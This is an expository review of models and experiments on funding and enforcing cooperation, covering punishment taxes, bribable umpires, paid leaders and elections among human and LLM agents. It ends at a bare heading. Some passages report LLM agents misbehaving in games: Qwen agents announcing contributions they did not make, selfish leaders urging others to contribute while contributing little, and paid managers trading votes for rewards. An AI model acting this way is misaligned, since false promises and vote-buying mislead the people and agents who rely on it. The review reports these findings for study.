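*Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population* by Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2023) models a tax that funds punishment. Every member of a five-member group pays the tax, and the group's punishers share the proceeds. Each punisher also bears a fixed cost. If all five members punish, each gets back exactly one tax payment, and if fewer do, each punisher gets more. Punishing is therefore profitable whenever the tax exceeds the cost, however many others punish. When the tax exceeded the cost in simulations on a grid, agents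 that both contributed and punished took over under most conditions, almost regardless of the multiplication factor.

Below that level, punishers gain only if few others in their group also punish. If the cost is 1 and the tax 0.3, a single punisher receives 1.5 and gains 0.5, while two punishers receive 0.75 each and lose 0.25. This helps to explain why punishing and non-punishing contributors could coexist at intermediate taxes. With a low tax and a high cost, punishers had little chance of surviving, and defectors often took over.

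Lee and colleagues also allowed agents to punish free-riders and live off the tax while contributing nothing themselves. At a tax of 0.3, a cost of 1 and a factor of 3.6, these punishers coexisted with ordinary defectors when fines were small. Larger fines drove the punishers out, because they fined each other. Contributors returned once the fine passed 0.27. The model assumes that the tax is collected, so it applies best where a platform can deduct the money before an agent receives it.

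### What people do with a fund

In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) tested the predictions of Sigmund and colleagues on 20 groups of five people. In each round, a player could stay out and receive €0.40, or join a public goods game and decide whether to contribute €0.50, which the researchers multiplied by 3.1. Players could pay €0.50 in advance for a "police" that fined each defector €1 for every player who had paid, or spend €0.50 afterwards to fine one defector €1. Some groups had only one of these options and eight groups had both. After the first ten of 25 rounds, contributors who didn't support punishment could be fined in the same way as defectors.

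When only the police were available, players seldom paid for them at first. Once non-payers faced fines, payments rose sharply, free-riding fell, and average earnings dropped by about a third. In the groups with both police and peer punishment, a majority paid for the police in 87.5% of the last ten rounds. No more than two players used peer punishment in any of these rounds.

Earnings drop because members pay for the police. If all five contribute and pay the fee, each earns €0.55, barely more than by staying out. If they all contribute but don't pay the fee, each earns €1.05. Traulsen and colleagues deliberately kept the fee high to see whether people would choose the stable arrangement over the more profitable one. They mention cheaper designs, such as fining only the member who deviates most.

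The late rounds are weak evidence that people prefer the police to peer punishment. A player who refused to pay for the police while the other four paid lost €4 to save €0.50, under a rule that the researchers had introduced. The first ten rounds are better evidence because refusing had no penalty. In those rounds, groups with both options used the police slightly more than peer punishment, although the model predicts that peer punishers should dominate. Cooperation was also high from the start, with or without fines for non-payers. The experiment supports the model's prediction that fining non-payers sustains the police fund, but it doesn't show that people need a fund to cooperate.

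### Tribute and the making of an enforcer

Models of funds and taxes begin with an enforcer in place. *A Model for the Emergence of New Political Actors* (Axelrod, 1995) simulates how one could arise by extortion. Ten actors sit in a circle, each with a wealth of between 300 and 500. Every year, three randomly chosen actors take turns, and each may demand up to 250 from a neighbour, which pays or fights. In a fight, each side loses a quarter of the other's wealth. An actor with 500 can destroy only 125, so a neighbour with 400 loses less by fighting than by paying 250. Demands succeed against actors that are already weak, or when the demander has become very rich.

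Payment also creates loyalty, because when one actor pays another, their commitment to each other rises by 10 percentage points. Commitment rises again whenever they fight on the same side and falls when they fight on opposite sides. Committed actors join each other's fights, contributing a share of their wealth that matches their commitment. In one run, actor 5 attacked actor 4 in year 9 and collected tribute from it a year later. In year 11 it used actor 4's support to extract tribute from actor 3, and by year 14 both were fighting beside actor 5 against actor 2.

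Actors often formed clusters whose members were at least 50% committed to one another. Axelrod treats these clusters as new political units because they met criteria he took largely from how states recognise one another. Members never rebelled against the strongest of them, the strong protected the weak, clusters acted together towards outsiders, and outsiders took this into account. Initial wealth did not predict who would dominate. Strong actors could also fall when small allies drew them into wars. In one run, such wars destroyed more than three-quarters of all wealth.

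Axelrod had the tragedy of the commons in mind, since a new political unit could regulate how much its members take from a shared resource. His model does not include such a resource, and its dominant actors use their power to collect more tribute from whichever member has become a profitable target. The simulation shows that payments to a strong neighbour can produce an authority without anyone agreeing to it, but it gives no reason to expect that authority to enforce a norm that benefits the group.

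### Taxes and deposits among artificial agents

In *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024), an early test with language models, agents paid a tax that nobody enforced. The researchers placed 25 taxpaying agents in the video game Minecraft under a law that required them to deposit 20% of their possessions in community chests. Every two minutes, a signal gave them 20 seconds to pay, and they deposited about 20% on average. Three other agents campaigned for or against taxes, and the taxpayers voted on changes to the law halfway through. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the tax rate fell to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. When the researchers kept the law fixed, payments did not change.

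The agents apparently paid because the law told them to. If so, a fee for shared enforcement would be easy to collect, at least from agents without strong instructions to enrich themselves. A few persuasive agents could still convince the others to vote to abolish the fund. However, the researchers had written the original law, and the chests the agents paid into did not fund enforcement.

Most work from 2025 also doesn't test whether LLM agents would keep up a fund by paying fees when they could leave that to others. *LLM Economist* (2025) and *TaxAgent* (2025) concern fiscal policy. In the first, simulated workers adjust how much they work in response to taxes, and in the second, a language model sets tax rates for simulated households. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents can join an institution with rewards and punishments, but they pay for these from a separate allowance they receive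 each round. GovSim-SelfGovern, in which agents govern a shared resource, starts with a full treasury.

Proposals from 2026 often avoid the problem by using deposits. Each agent's own deposit funds the penalty for free-riding, so there is no fee for others to withhold. If each of the five agents hands over 0.5 and gets it back only by contributing, free-riding gains an agent 0.4 but loses it 0.5, so contributing is the best reply. When everyone contributes, everyone gets the deposit back and earns 2.

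*Refundable Deposits* (2026) formally analyzes games with a known last round. Nobody can respond to defection in that round, so calculating players defect in it. This removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. A deposit refunded after the last round gives players something to lose until then. The analysis shows that players have an incentive to make the deposits, and that it is best to collect them as late as possible because money now is worth more than money later. The scheme still requires an intermediary that is bound to return the money. For artificial agents, the paper suggests a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds and releases them under fixed conditions.

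Much of the technology exists. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) traces it from x402, a protocol launched in May 2025 that lets software pay for data and computing over the web, to ERC-8004, an August 2025 proposal for registries of agents' identities and reputations. It also warns that a good reputation brings an agent more business, which makes a single act of cheating more profitable. An agent that can return under a new name escapes its bad reputation but still loses its deposit.

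Designers have not settled how large deposits should be or where forfeited money should go. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes deposits of computing time that agents lose if they break a contract, but leaves the detailed mechanism to future work. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists among its open problems the size of forfeits and the risk that deposits shut some kinds of agent out of the market. The *AgentCity* (2026) design splits each forfeited deposit equally between a treasury and an insurance pool. A treasury that relied on forfeits would run short when agents behaved well, and would gain from any finding of a violation, even a false one.

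## Leaders with power to direct or punish

A group can leave enforcement to one of its members instead of paying into a fund. *Foresight in a Game of Leadership* defines a leader as anyone with "non-random differential influence over group behavior", which covers role models and volunteers as well as managers and punishers. Some leaders can only propose a plan and coordinate the others. They can't penalize an agent for ignoring the plan, so free-riding remains as profitable as before. A leader who can also impose fines can make it less profitable.

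When everyone in a group can punish everyone else, members may punish too much or too little because they don't know what the others will do. Giving the power to one member can avoid this problem. *Group leaders establish cooperative norms that persist in subsequent interactions* adds that a single punisher can greatly reduce the cost of punishment. But it isn't obvious why one agent would do this work for the rest.

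### The case for a paid enforcer

In *A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups*, Hooper, Kaplan and Boone (2010) propose that a leader can take a share of what the group produces. The leader checks every member in every round and fines those who don't contribute. The leader's income falls when contributions fall, so enforcement can be profitable.

Adding a leader to the five-agent public goods game can benefit both the leader and the members. In this example, the leader keeps its own 10 tokens and spends 1 token per round checking each member. If all five members contribute, the pool pays out 150 tokens. The leader gains if its share exceeds the 5 tokens it spends on checking, which is about 3% of the pool. The members gain if the leader takes less than two-thirds of the pool, because each then keeps more than the 10 tokens they would have without cooperation.

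The leader's share within this range depends on competition. If several agents are willing to lead and the group picks the one who asks for the smallest share, the share falls until leading earns no more than following. With five members, that happens at about 14%. The table compares this arrangement with one in which all members contribute and each checks all the others, again at 1 token per check.

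| Members | Payoff per member if everyone checks everyone | Payoff per member under a leader | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 25.8 | 13.9% |
| 10 | 21 | 27.3 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 11 | 28.1 | 6.3% |

In the group of five, mutual checking uses slightly fewer resources. But it isn't stable, because a member that contributes but leaves the checking to others earns 30 instead of 26. Hooper and colleagues found that mutual monitoring declines as groups grow, and that a leader works better when the group is too large or checking is too demanding for members to do it themselves.

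Members can withhold the leader's share, just as they can withhold the fee for a common fund, unless the leader deducts it in advance or fines those who don't pay. In the experiment reported in *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game* (Ozono, Jin and colleagues, 2016), followers chose whether to support a leader who could punish them, so the leader depended on voluntary payments.

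The theory fits some of the evidence about human societies. Inuit in northern Alaska hunted bowhead whales of around 10,000 kg in crews of seven to ten under a formal chief. The nearby Mackenzie Inuit hunted much smaller beluga whales from one-man kayaks, kept what they speared and had much weaker leadership. Irrigation fits the theory less well. Hooper and colleagues cite a review that found separate households can often maintain very large irrigation systems, and that only defence, water rights and disputes seemed to require a powerful leader. Whether a group benefits from a leader therefore depends on the task as well as the group's size.

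The argument also assumes that members can replace the leader. If ousting a leader costs them something, the leader can raise its share by almost that much. Members may also have invested in skills that are useful only under the current leader, much as a company might build its agents around one platform. If nobody else can lead, the leader in the example can take nearly two-thirds of the pool and leave each member with little more than its initial 10 tokens.

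Finally, the leader in this model cannot take bribes or neglect its duties. A real leader whose members had become used to contributing could stop checking, save 5 tokens a round and lose nothing until somebody noticed.

### Bribes and the cost of checking

Lee, Iwasa and colleagues (2019), in *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption*, modelled enforcers who can be bribed. Randomly paired players play the donation game, and each pays an umpire a fee. An honest umpire fines defectors, while a corrupt one instead accepts a bribe smaller than the fine. Before paying the fee, a player can pay to learn whether the umpire is honest, and can then leave.

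In the main example, cooperating costs 0.5 and gives the partner 1. The fee and the bribe are 0.2 each, checking costs 0.1, and the fine is 2. The table shows what a player earns when its partner cooperates without checking.

| Player | Honest umpire | Corrupt umpire |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without checking | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Checks, and cooperates only if the umpire is honest | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Defects without checking | −1.2 | 0.6 |

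Players and umpires both tend to imitate those who earn more. As long as the umpires are honest, cooperators earn 0.2 if they check and 0.3 if they don't, so checking dies out. Corrupt umpires then earn as much as honest ones while everyone cooperates. Once a few players defect and pay bribes, corrupt umpires earn more, so corruption spreads and defection spreads with it.

Cooperators who check now have an advantage because they lose only 0.1 by walking away, while two defectors who meet each lose 0.4 in fees and bribes and get nothing from each other. If all umpires are corrupt, the population settles at three-quarters cooperators who check and one-quarter defectors. Only pairs of defectors, one in sixteen, stay to play, so a corrupt umpire earns an average of 0.05 per pair, whereas an honest one would earn 0.4. Honest umpires return, checking stops being worthwhile, and the cycle begins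 again.

In a simulation with 50 players and 10 umpires, corruption rose and fell in cycles, and honest umpires outnumbered corrupt ones by about two to one over time. Larger populations with more random experimentation could instead settle at a steady level of corruption. A single umpire who always chose the more profitable option would produce similar cycles, so corruption doesn't depend on umpires copying one another.

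Honesty returns only if checking is cheap. With a fee *f* and a bribe *B*, its cost must be below

√(*f*(*f* + *B*))

which is about 0.28 in the example. If checking cost 0.29, more players would defect rather than check, and corrupt umpires would earn 0.42 per pair, slightly more than an honest newcomer. The recovery also depends on players being able to leave. Agents that share an electricity reserve cannot do that, so a corrupt enforcer would not lose its clients when they found out.

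*Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In its model, corrupt punishers free-ride without being punished themselves. If cooperators make small payments to punishers, ones who follow the rules can replace the corrupt ones, and the resulting societies are highly stable. However, the two models deal with different kinds of corruption. Paying punishers may remove their need to free-ride, but the umpires in the other model take bribes on top of a fee they already receive.

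### Leaders that nobody appointed

Leaders can also emerge without being appointed or paid. *Cooperation, social networks, and the emergence of leadership in a prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmermann and Eguiluz, 2005) describes agents that play with their neighbours on a network and copy whichever neighbour earns most. Depending on how satisfied they are and what they play, agents can also punish a neighbour by cutting the tie between them. A randomly chosen agent then replaces the lost partner.

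*Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks* (Eguíluz, San Miguel and colleagues, 2007) describes a population that usually ends up with either no cooperators or only a small minority of defectors. In the cooperative outcome, the cooperators with the highest payoffs become leaders because many others imitate them. The other two roles are conformists, who are dissatisfied but keep cooperating, and exploiters, who defect and earn more than the average cooperator. All agents start out equal, so the roles come from the way the network develops.

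A cooperator that earns 3 would normally copy a defecting neighbour that earns 6. But if it is also tied to a leader that earns 10 from ten cooperating partners, it copies the leader and keeps cooperating. The leader's influence also makes the network fragile, because if the leader defects by accident, it earns even more at first and its partners copy the defection. Zimmermann and Eguiluz found that disturbing the leaders set off cascades in which the population swung between almost complete defection and full cooperation.

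These leaders cannot give orders. They have influence only if others copy success, and experiments have found little evidence that LLM agents do. *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), an early study with LLM agents, examined something closer to political authority, in which agents submit to another agent in the group.

### Leaders who can only persuade

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim, the test in which agents harvest from a shared pool. In their version, AgentElect, groups of eight agents tried to sustain the pool for six cycles. After each harvest, the remaining stock grew by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the pool's capacity.

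In groups with elections, four of the eight agents were candidates and the other four voted. At the start of each cycle, the candidates proposed policies, and the candidate with the most votes became leader. All agents then chose privately how much to harvest. Only the leader saw what each agent had taken. It reported to the group, truthfully or not, and opened a discussion.

The researchers gave the candidates different values, based on social value orientation, a psychological measure of how much weight people put on others' rewards compared with their own. Altruistic candidates put the group first even at their own expense, and prosocial ones aimed for a high group reward. Individualistic candidates pursued their own reward, and competitive ones also aimed for the others to do badly. For comparison, some groups had one permanent leader and others had none.

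Across 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than leaderless groups, and their pools lasted 128.6% longer. The table shows the results for GPT-4o when the prompt encouraged honesty.

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived, out of 6 | Runs that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Elected, average | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |
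| Permanent, average | 167 | 3.8 | 53% |
| Permanent, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |
| Permanent, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 80% |
| Permanent, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 40% |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |

Part of the gain from elections may come from the agents' instructions rather than from leadership. Half the agents in the elected groups had instructions about their values, while none in the leaderless groups did. Altruistic candidates took so little that they helped to preserve the pool whether or not they won. But the instructions can hardly explain the whole gain. In groups with a permanent prosocial leader, only the leader had such instructions, yet the pool lasted about three times as long as in leaderless groups. In groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents, only four of which were candidates, pools lasted 5.6 cycles with elections, while leaderless groups emptied theirs in the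 first cycle of every run.

The agents may not have needed a leader, since a group without one might have done as well if it had received a sensible shared harvest policy at the start of each cycle.

Comparing elections with the average permanent leader also favors elections, because that average includes competitive leaders, who took about a third of the pool for themselves each cycle. Voters rarely chose competitive candidates and mostly preferred prosocial or altruistic ones, so an election protects a group that doesn't know its candidates' values in advance. A designer who does know them could instead appoint a permanent prosocial leader, which did better than elections in these GPT-4o runs.

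No leader in Faulkner and colleagues' study could compel anyone to follow its policy. With a full pool and average regrowth, each agent could sustainably take 6.25 units per cycle. In GPT-4o groups with one candidate of each type, the competitive candidate took 11.5 on average, while the altruistic one took 4.7. Other agents could criticise a greedy member in the discussion but could not fine it. The researchers leave enforcement of the group's rules to future work.

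### When selfish leaders did better

An earlier study found the opposite pattern. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) had five Gemini 1.5 Flash agents play Port of Mars, a game about a settlement whose shared infrastructure decays. In each of nine rounds, players divided their time between repairing the infrastructure and pursuing their own goals. If the infrastructure failed completely, the game ended and nobody won.

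The five players had different social value orientations, from slightly competitive to altruistic, and the researchers named one of them leader. The leader had no power to punish. The more altruistic the leader was, the less often the group survived.

Slumbers and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, selfish leaders urged the others to contribute while contributing little themselves. One told the group, "Remember, the Port's health comes first", and then planned to spend only a minimal amount of time on it. Second, altruistic players already contributed close to the maximum, so becoming leader could hardly make them give more.

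The Port of Mars results don't necessarily conflict with AgentElect's. In Port of Mars, every group had the same five kinds of player, and the only difference was which one led. A selfish leader could get the altruists to make up for what it didn't contribute. In AgentElect, replacing a permanent prosocial leader with a competitive one also added a heavy harvester to the group. AgentElect's leaders wrote policies too, so their values could influence everyone else's harvest.

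Simply having a leader did little to help groups survive in Port of Mars. When everyone knew who the leader was, groups survived about 83% of the time on average, compared with 81% for similar groups without a leader. Survival fell to about 67% when only the leader knew of its role or when everyone except the leader knew.

### A manager with a budget for fines

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a Hierarchical Game in which five agents each receive 20 tokens per round and contribute to a pool that is multiplied by 1.6. One agent, the manager, sees what each agent contributed, while the others see only the total. The manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent takes 3 tokens from an agent or gives it 3. Every five rounds, the manager defends its record, candidates make speeches and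 send private messages, and the group votes. Other versions of the game have a permanent manager, a rotating one or none.

The manager pays for fines and rewards out of its own earnings, but it can still have a reason to punish. An agent gains 13.6 tokens by keeping its 20 instead of contributing them. A fine of 15 outweighs that gain and costs the manager 5. If the free-rider then contributes, the manager's share of the pool rises by 6.4 tokens per round. However, the budget covers only two such fines at a time, so the manager could not fine three determined free-riders this much at once.

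The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus in June 2026. Newer models have since replaced all of them at the frontier. Most setups had five runs of 20 rounds, and some had only two runs.

Groups of Grok agents cooperated 16% of the time without a manager and 100% of the time with one. "Cooperation" in the table means any contribution above zero. But only the agents in managed groups could talk to each other, and another experiment shows how much communication mattered.

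| Group | No talk, no manager | Talk, no manager | Talk and a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok only | 16%, and 4.5% when repeated | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen only | 0% in both tests | 62% | 56% to 76% |
| Five different models | Not tested | 80.5% to 99.5% | 99% to 100% |

Talk alone accounts for nearly all of Grok's improvement, and it improved Qwen's results about as much as a manager did. Small differences are weak evidence, because Gemini agents cooperated 96% of the time in one test of the silent condition and 55.5% in the other.

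The mixed groups are better evidence that managers help, because all of them could talk. Without a manager, the group that left out Qwen reached 99.5%, but the five that included it reached only 80.5% to 90%. With an elected manager, every mixed group reached at least 99%.

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that peers can get a single defector to cooperate, but not two. This was true of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent, which cooperated 99.5% of the time without a manager, but the conclusion is less convincing for other groups. When Qwen played with Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek, all of which usually cooperated, the group cooperated only 85.5% of the time. If the other four always contributed, Qwen would have contributed in little more than a quarter of rounds.

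Managers may not have needed to use their powers much. In six tests with a manager from one model and four workers from another, the managers neither punished nor rewarded anyone, yet at least 91% of choices were cooperative. The possibility of a fine may have been enough to produce cooperation, or the agents may have responded to talk and the manager's title. Testing a manager with no budget would help separate these explanations, but none of the experiments did this.

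In the same tests, workers' cooperation sometimes depended on which model managed them. Qwen workers cooperated 91% to 95% of the time under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o, considerably more than under a Qwen manager. Claude workers contributed something in every round under a Qwen manager, but only 10 tokens on average, half of what they had. Under a Grok manager they contributed almost everything.

Qwen still broke its promises under a manager. In 13% to 33% of its messages that contained a promise, it announced a contribution substantially different from the one it made. These false promises did not hide free-riding from the manager, the only agent that could punish it, because the manager could see individual contributions. They could still mislead the other workers, who saw only the total.

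### Pay, secrecy and re-election

In another experiment, the manager received a salary of 5 tokens per round. The table shows how many private deal offers agents made per 100 turns.

| Model | Unpaid manager | Paid manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Seyedin and colleagues describe these offers as exchanges of votes for rewards. Some clearly were, but others look harmless. Several of the published examples propose only that two agents contribute the same amount, and don't mention a vote. The researchers also had not checked the classification against human judgement. The parties kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from vote to reward.

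In Hooper and colleagues' theory, the leader earns more when the group produces more, which gives it a reason to enforce. The manager's salary is fixed regardless of performance, so it mainly rewards winning the election. Paying the manager a share of the pool instead might reduce deal-making, or at least lead to deals that serve the group.

Secrecy had a smaller effect. Normally, everyone saw whom the manager punished and why. In an anonymous version, agents that lost tokens did not learn who had punished them or for what reason. The rate of broken promises rose from zero to 2.0% for Claude, 2.4% for GPT-4o and 4.3% for Grok, while Qwen's stayed at about 21%. With so few runs, the increases could be due to chance. The agents could also have guessed who punished them, because only the manager could punish, so they mainly lost the explanation. Without it, a fine gives little guidance about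 what to do differently.

Elections rarely removed a manager. In single-model groups, the first elected manager won all 27 later elections. Mixed groups changed managers in 4 of 48 elections, each time between Claude and Grok. Votes were spread over several candidates, and the manager won because it needed only more votes than any single challenger. A run-off between the top two would show whether a majority wanted the manager to stay.

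This result suggests that the right to replace a leader may put little pressure on the leader, which is a concern for the theory of the paid enforcer. It is weaker evidence that the agents kept bad managers in power, because many of these groups were already cooperating almost fully, and voters in a single-model group could only replace their manager with another copy of the same model. Seyedin and colleagues recommend term limits. Among identical agents, a term limit would end any private deals the old manager had made, but the new manager would have the same dispositions.

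## How agents adopt or write their own institutions

In most of the experiments with funds and managers, researchers decided which institution a group would have. Agents can also choose their own by moving to a group that has the rules they want, voting on their own group's rules, or writing new ones.

### Moving to a group with sanctions

When agents can move between groups, an institution can spread without anyone having to persuade others to agree to it. If groups with sanctions do better, agents can compare results and join one. For this to work, such a group must already exist, and agents must be free to leave their own group and able to see how others are doing. Someone in the new group also has to do the punishing, and newcomers may join only for the benefits.

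Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this in 2006 with 84 people in seven populations of 12 (Gürerk, 2007, *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*). In each of 30 rounds, participants chose a group with or without sanctions, then played a public goods game with everyone who had made the same choice. Each had 20 tokens, and the researchers multiplied contributions by 1.6. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could keep or spend on each other. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took away 3.

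Each member earns 52 tokens if everyone contributes fully and nobody spends anything on sanctions, and 40 if nobody contributes. In a group of 12, a contributor gets back 0.13 of each token contributed, so a member gains about 17.3 tokens by keeping all 20. Six punishment tokens are enough to cancel that gain.

In the first round, 37% of participants chose the group with sanctions. They contributed more than the others (12.7 tokens against 7.3) but earned less (38.1 against 44.4), because they punished heavily. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free-riders in the other group. By the last round, 93% of participants were in the sanctioning group and contributed 19.4 tokens on average, while the few in the other group contributed nothing.

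Agents that only copied the highest earners would at first have chosen the group without sanctions, where free-riders earned 49.7 tokens in round one, more than anybody else. Gürerk credits a minority for the shift to the sanctioning group. About 13% of participants joined that group at once, contributed at least 15 tokens and punished those who gave little. Most later arrivals did the same, and 63% punished others immediately after moving, although nobody could penalise them for not doing so. As free-riding became rare, punishing reduced earnings less and less. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned 98.7% as much as those who didn't, so the second-order free-rider problem remained but was very small.

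Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. More than 80% of participants ended up in the sanctioning group in every laboratory except Oxford, where 64% did. Members of that group earned significantly more in the last round in all laboratories except Oxford and Warsaw. The early reluctance to choose sanctions did not recur, and between 53% and 69% of participants chose them in the first round.

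People can also join a sanctioning group without contributing much to it. In Valencia, 92% of participants finished in the sanctioning group but contributed only 10.7 tokens on average. All seven laboratories used the same prices for rewards and punishments, and Lo Iacono and colleagues point out that nobody knows how expensive punishment could become before people stopped choosing it.

### Language models with the same choice

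*Corrupted by Reasoning* gave this choice to groups of seven LLM agents, all copies of one model, for 15 rounds, with the same payoffs as in the human experiment. The agents could not talk to each other, and the prompt told them the rules but gave them no goal. They kept whatever they did not spend on sanctions, so punishing others still lowered an agent's own payoff.

The table shows how often agents chose the sanctioning group, their average contribution out of 20 tokens, and how many punishment tokens they used for each reward token. The last five rows are for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

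| Players | Chose sanctions | Contribution | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 92.9% | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70.5% | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
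| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

The comparison somewhat favors people, because the human figure of 92.9% comes from the last round and the human average of 18.3 tokens covers only members of the sanctioning group, while the figures for the models cover all agents in all rounds.

Every model rewarded more than it punished. Rewards work badly with people. In a follow-up experiment, Gürerk offered a group whose members could reward but not punish, and cooperation there started fairly high but fell to a low level. A group that could only punish did as well as one that could do both. In another of his experiments, team leaders chose between rewards and fines. Almost all started with rewards, but most ended with fines, and cooperation under rewards broke down completely.

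This is partly because an agent in a group of seven gains 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20, so a contributor would need more than 15 reward tokens every round to be better off than a free-rider who received none. The threat of six punishment tokens has the same effect, and agents spend no tokens on punishment while everyone contributes. The rewards therefore may not explain why Llama or GPT-4o agents kept contributing. These agents may have contributed by default, as the newer models tested by Huynh and colleagues did. Comparison groups without the sanctioning option would have helped to settle this, but the main experiment had none.

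The reasoning models' weak cooperation is also less uniform than the paper's title suggests. In 69% of its decisions, o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer. It correctly explained that contributing nothing maximised its payoff in a group without sanctions. At low and medium effort, o3-mini seldom free-rode, but its contributions stayed close to 10 tokens whatever happened. The results for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini each come from a single run. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and the researchers ran the experiment in early 2025.

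Later studies have used parts of this design with other models. Seyedin and colleagues cite the 2006 experiment as one source for their Hierarchical Game, but they assigned each group its form of management. In Teo's experiment with Qwen models, every group in the punishment condition had to use punishment. Neither study shows whether newer agents would choose to move to a group with sanctions.

### Voting for a stricter rule

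Agents that can move freely can also leave behind the rules an institution needs. In *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) studied this with people who could pay a tax to fund a central authority, like the "police" in the earlier experiment on pool punishment. One version of the authority punished only free-riders, and a stricter version also punished members who didn't pay the tax.

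The Max Planck Society's *Democracy pays* describes an experiment in which players who could switch between communities at any time tended to prefer the lenient one. Hardly anyone there paid the tax, and contributions to the common pot then fell too. In another version, players voted once, and the majority's choice bound everyone for all rounds. They chose the stricter authority, which eventually left them better off.

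The second-order free-rider problem may explain the difference. Someone who moves to a lenient community can hope to skip the tax while others there pay it, but if everyone skips it, the fines stop. A vote removes that hope because the lenient rule would apply to everyone.

However, players who voted in the experiment also gave up the chance to reconsider, while those who moved could move again in every round. The benefit that Hilbe and colleagues call a "democracy premium" may therefore come from being bound by the choice rather than from voting. This difference matters for software agents because an owner who dislikes the outcome of a vote may withdraw the agent. A vote solves the problem only if something holds the losing side to the result and the ballot includes a suitable rule.

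*Inherited Institutions* reports an experiment in which human participants cooperated more under an institution their group had voted for than under the same institution imposed at random. A second generation, who inherited the institution, showed no such improvement. An LLM agent that joins a system long after the vote, or starts each task without memory of it, is in a similar position to the second generation.

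### Votes on rules in plain language

LLM agents have voted on contracts in a test called CoopEval, and on norms they proposed themselves in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). In the latter experiment, the agents fished in a shared lake without being told how effort translated into long-run results. After each round, an agent could punish another by giving up some of its own payoff. Each agent then proposed a rule in a short text, and all of them voted. The winning text appeared in every agent's prompt in the next round, but no software enforced it.

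Some agents started with a selfish belief, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant", and others with an altruistic one. A society survived until the fish ran out or an agent starved, and each run lasted at most 50 rounds. For three of the seven models, the researchers also removed the vote, the information about successful peers, or both.

| What agents had | Average survival |
|---|---|
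| Neither | 16.2 rounds |
| Information about successful peers | 17.6 rounds |
| Both | about 23 rounds |
| The vote | 27.1 rounds |

The figure for both together follows from the other published averages. Voting made more difference than learning from successful peers, and adding such learning to a vote seems to have produced worse results than voting alone. A peer that catches a lot of fish today looks successful even if it is emptying the lake. In the grid models, copying success allows cooperation to spread, but here it may have undermined a rule the group had just adopted.

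Survival time varied widely between models. With only the vote, GPT-4o societies lasted 16.7 rounds, while those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 lasted 32.3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, also outlasted all six other models in the full version of the game when fish were plentiful. GPT-4o kept proposing nearly the same fishing effort, while DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its proposals early on and cautiously raised them after round 40. The result of a vote depends on the quality of the proposals, so agents that don't revise theirs gain little from voting every round.

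### Ostrom's principles in software

If no existing group has a suitable institution and nobody has put one on a ballot, agents have to write their own. They need to predict what a rule will do, get the others to accept it and have a way to carry it out.

Ostrom studied long-lived fisheries and irrigation systems and identified eight design principles that can guide what such rules should contain. The resource and its users have clear boundaries, and the rules suit local conditions. Users help change the rules, and they monitor one another or employ monitors who answer to them. They impose penalties that start small and grow with repeated violations, and they can settle disputes cheaply. Outside authorities respect their right to organise, and large systems are made up of smaller, nested ones.

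In 2012 Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis translated six of these principles into a formal logic that tracks how events change what each agent may or must do. A program could then work out at any moment who was entitled to vote, claim resources or impose a penalty. In their simulations, institutions that followed more of the principles tended to retain their members and sustain their resource for longer. The researchers had formalised the rules in advance, whereas a language model can write a rule that nobody foresaw.

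### Laws written as code

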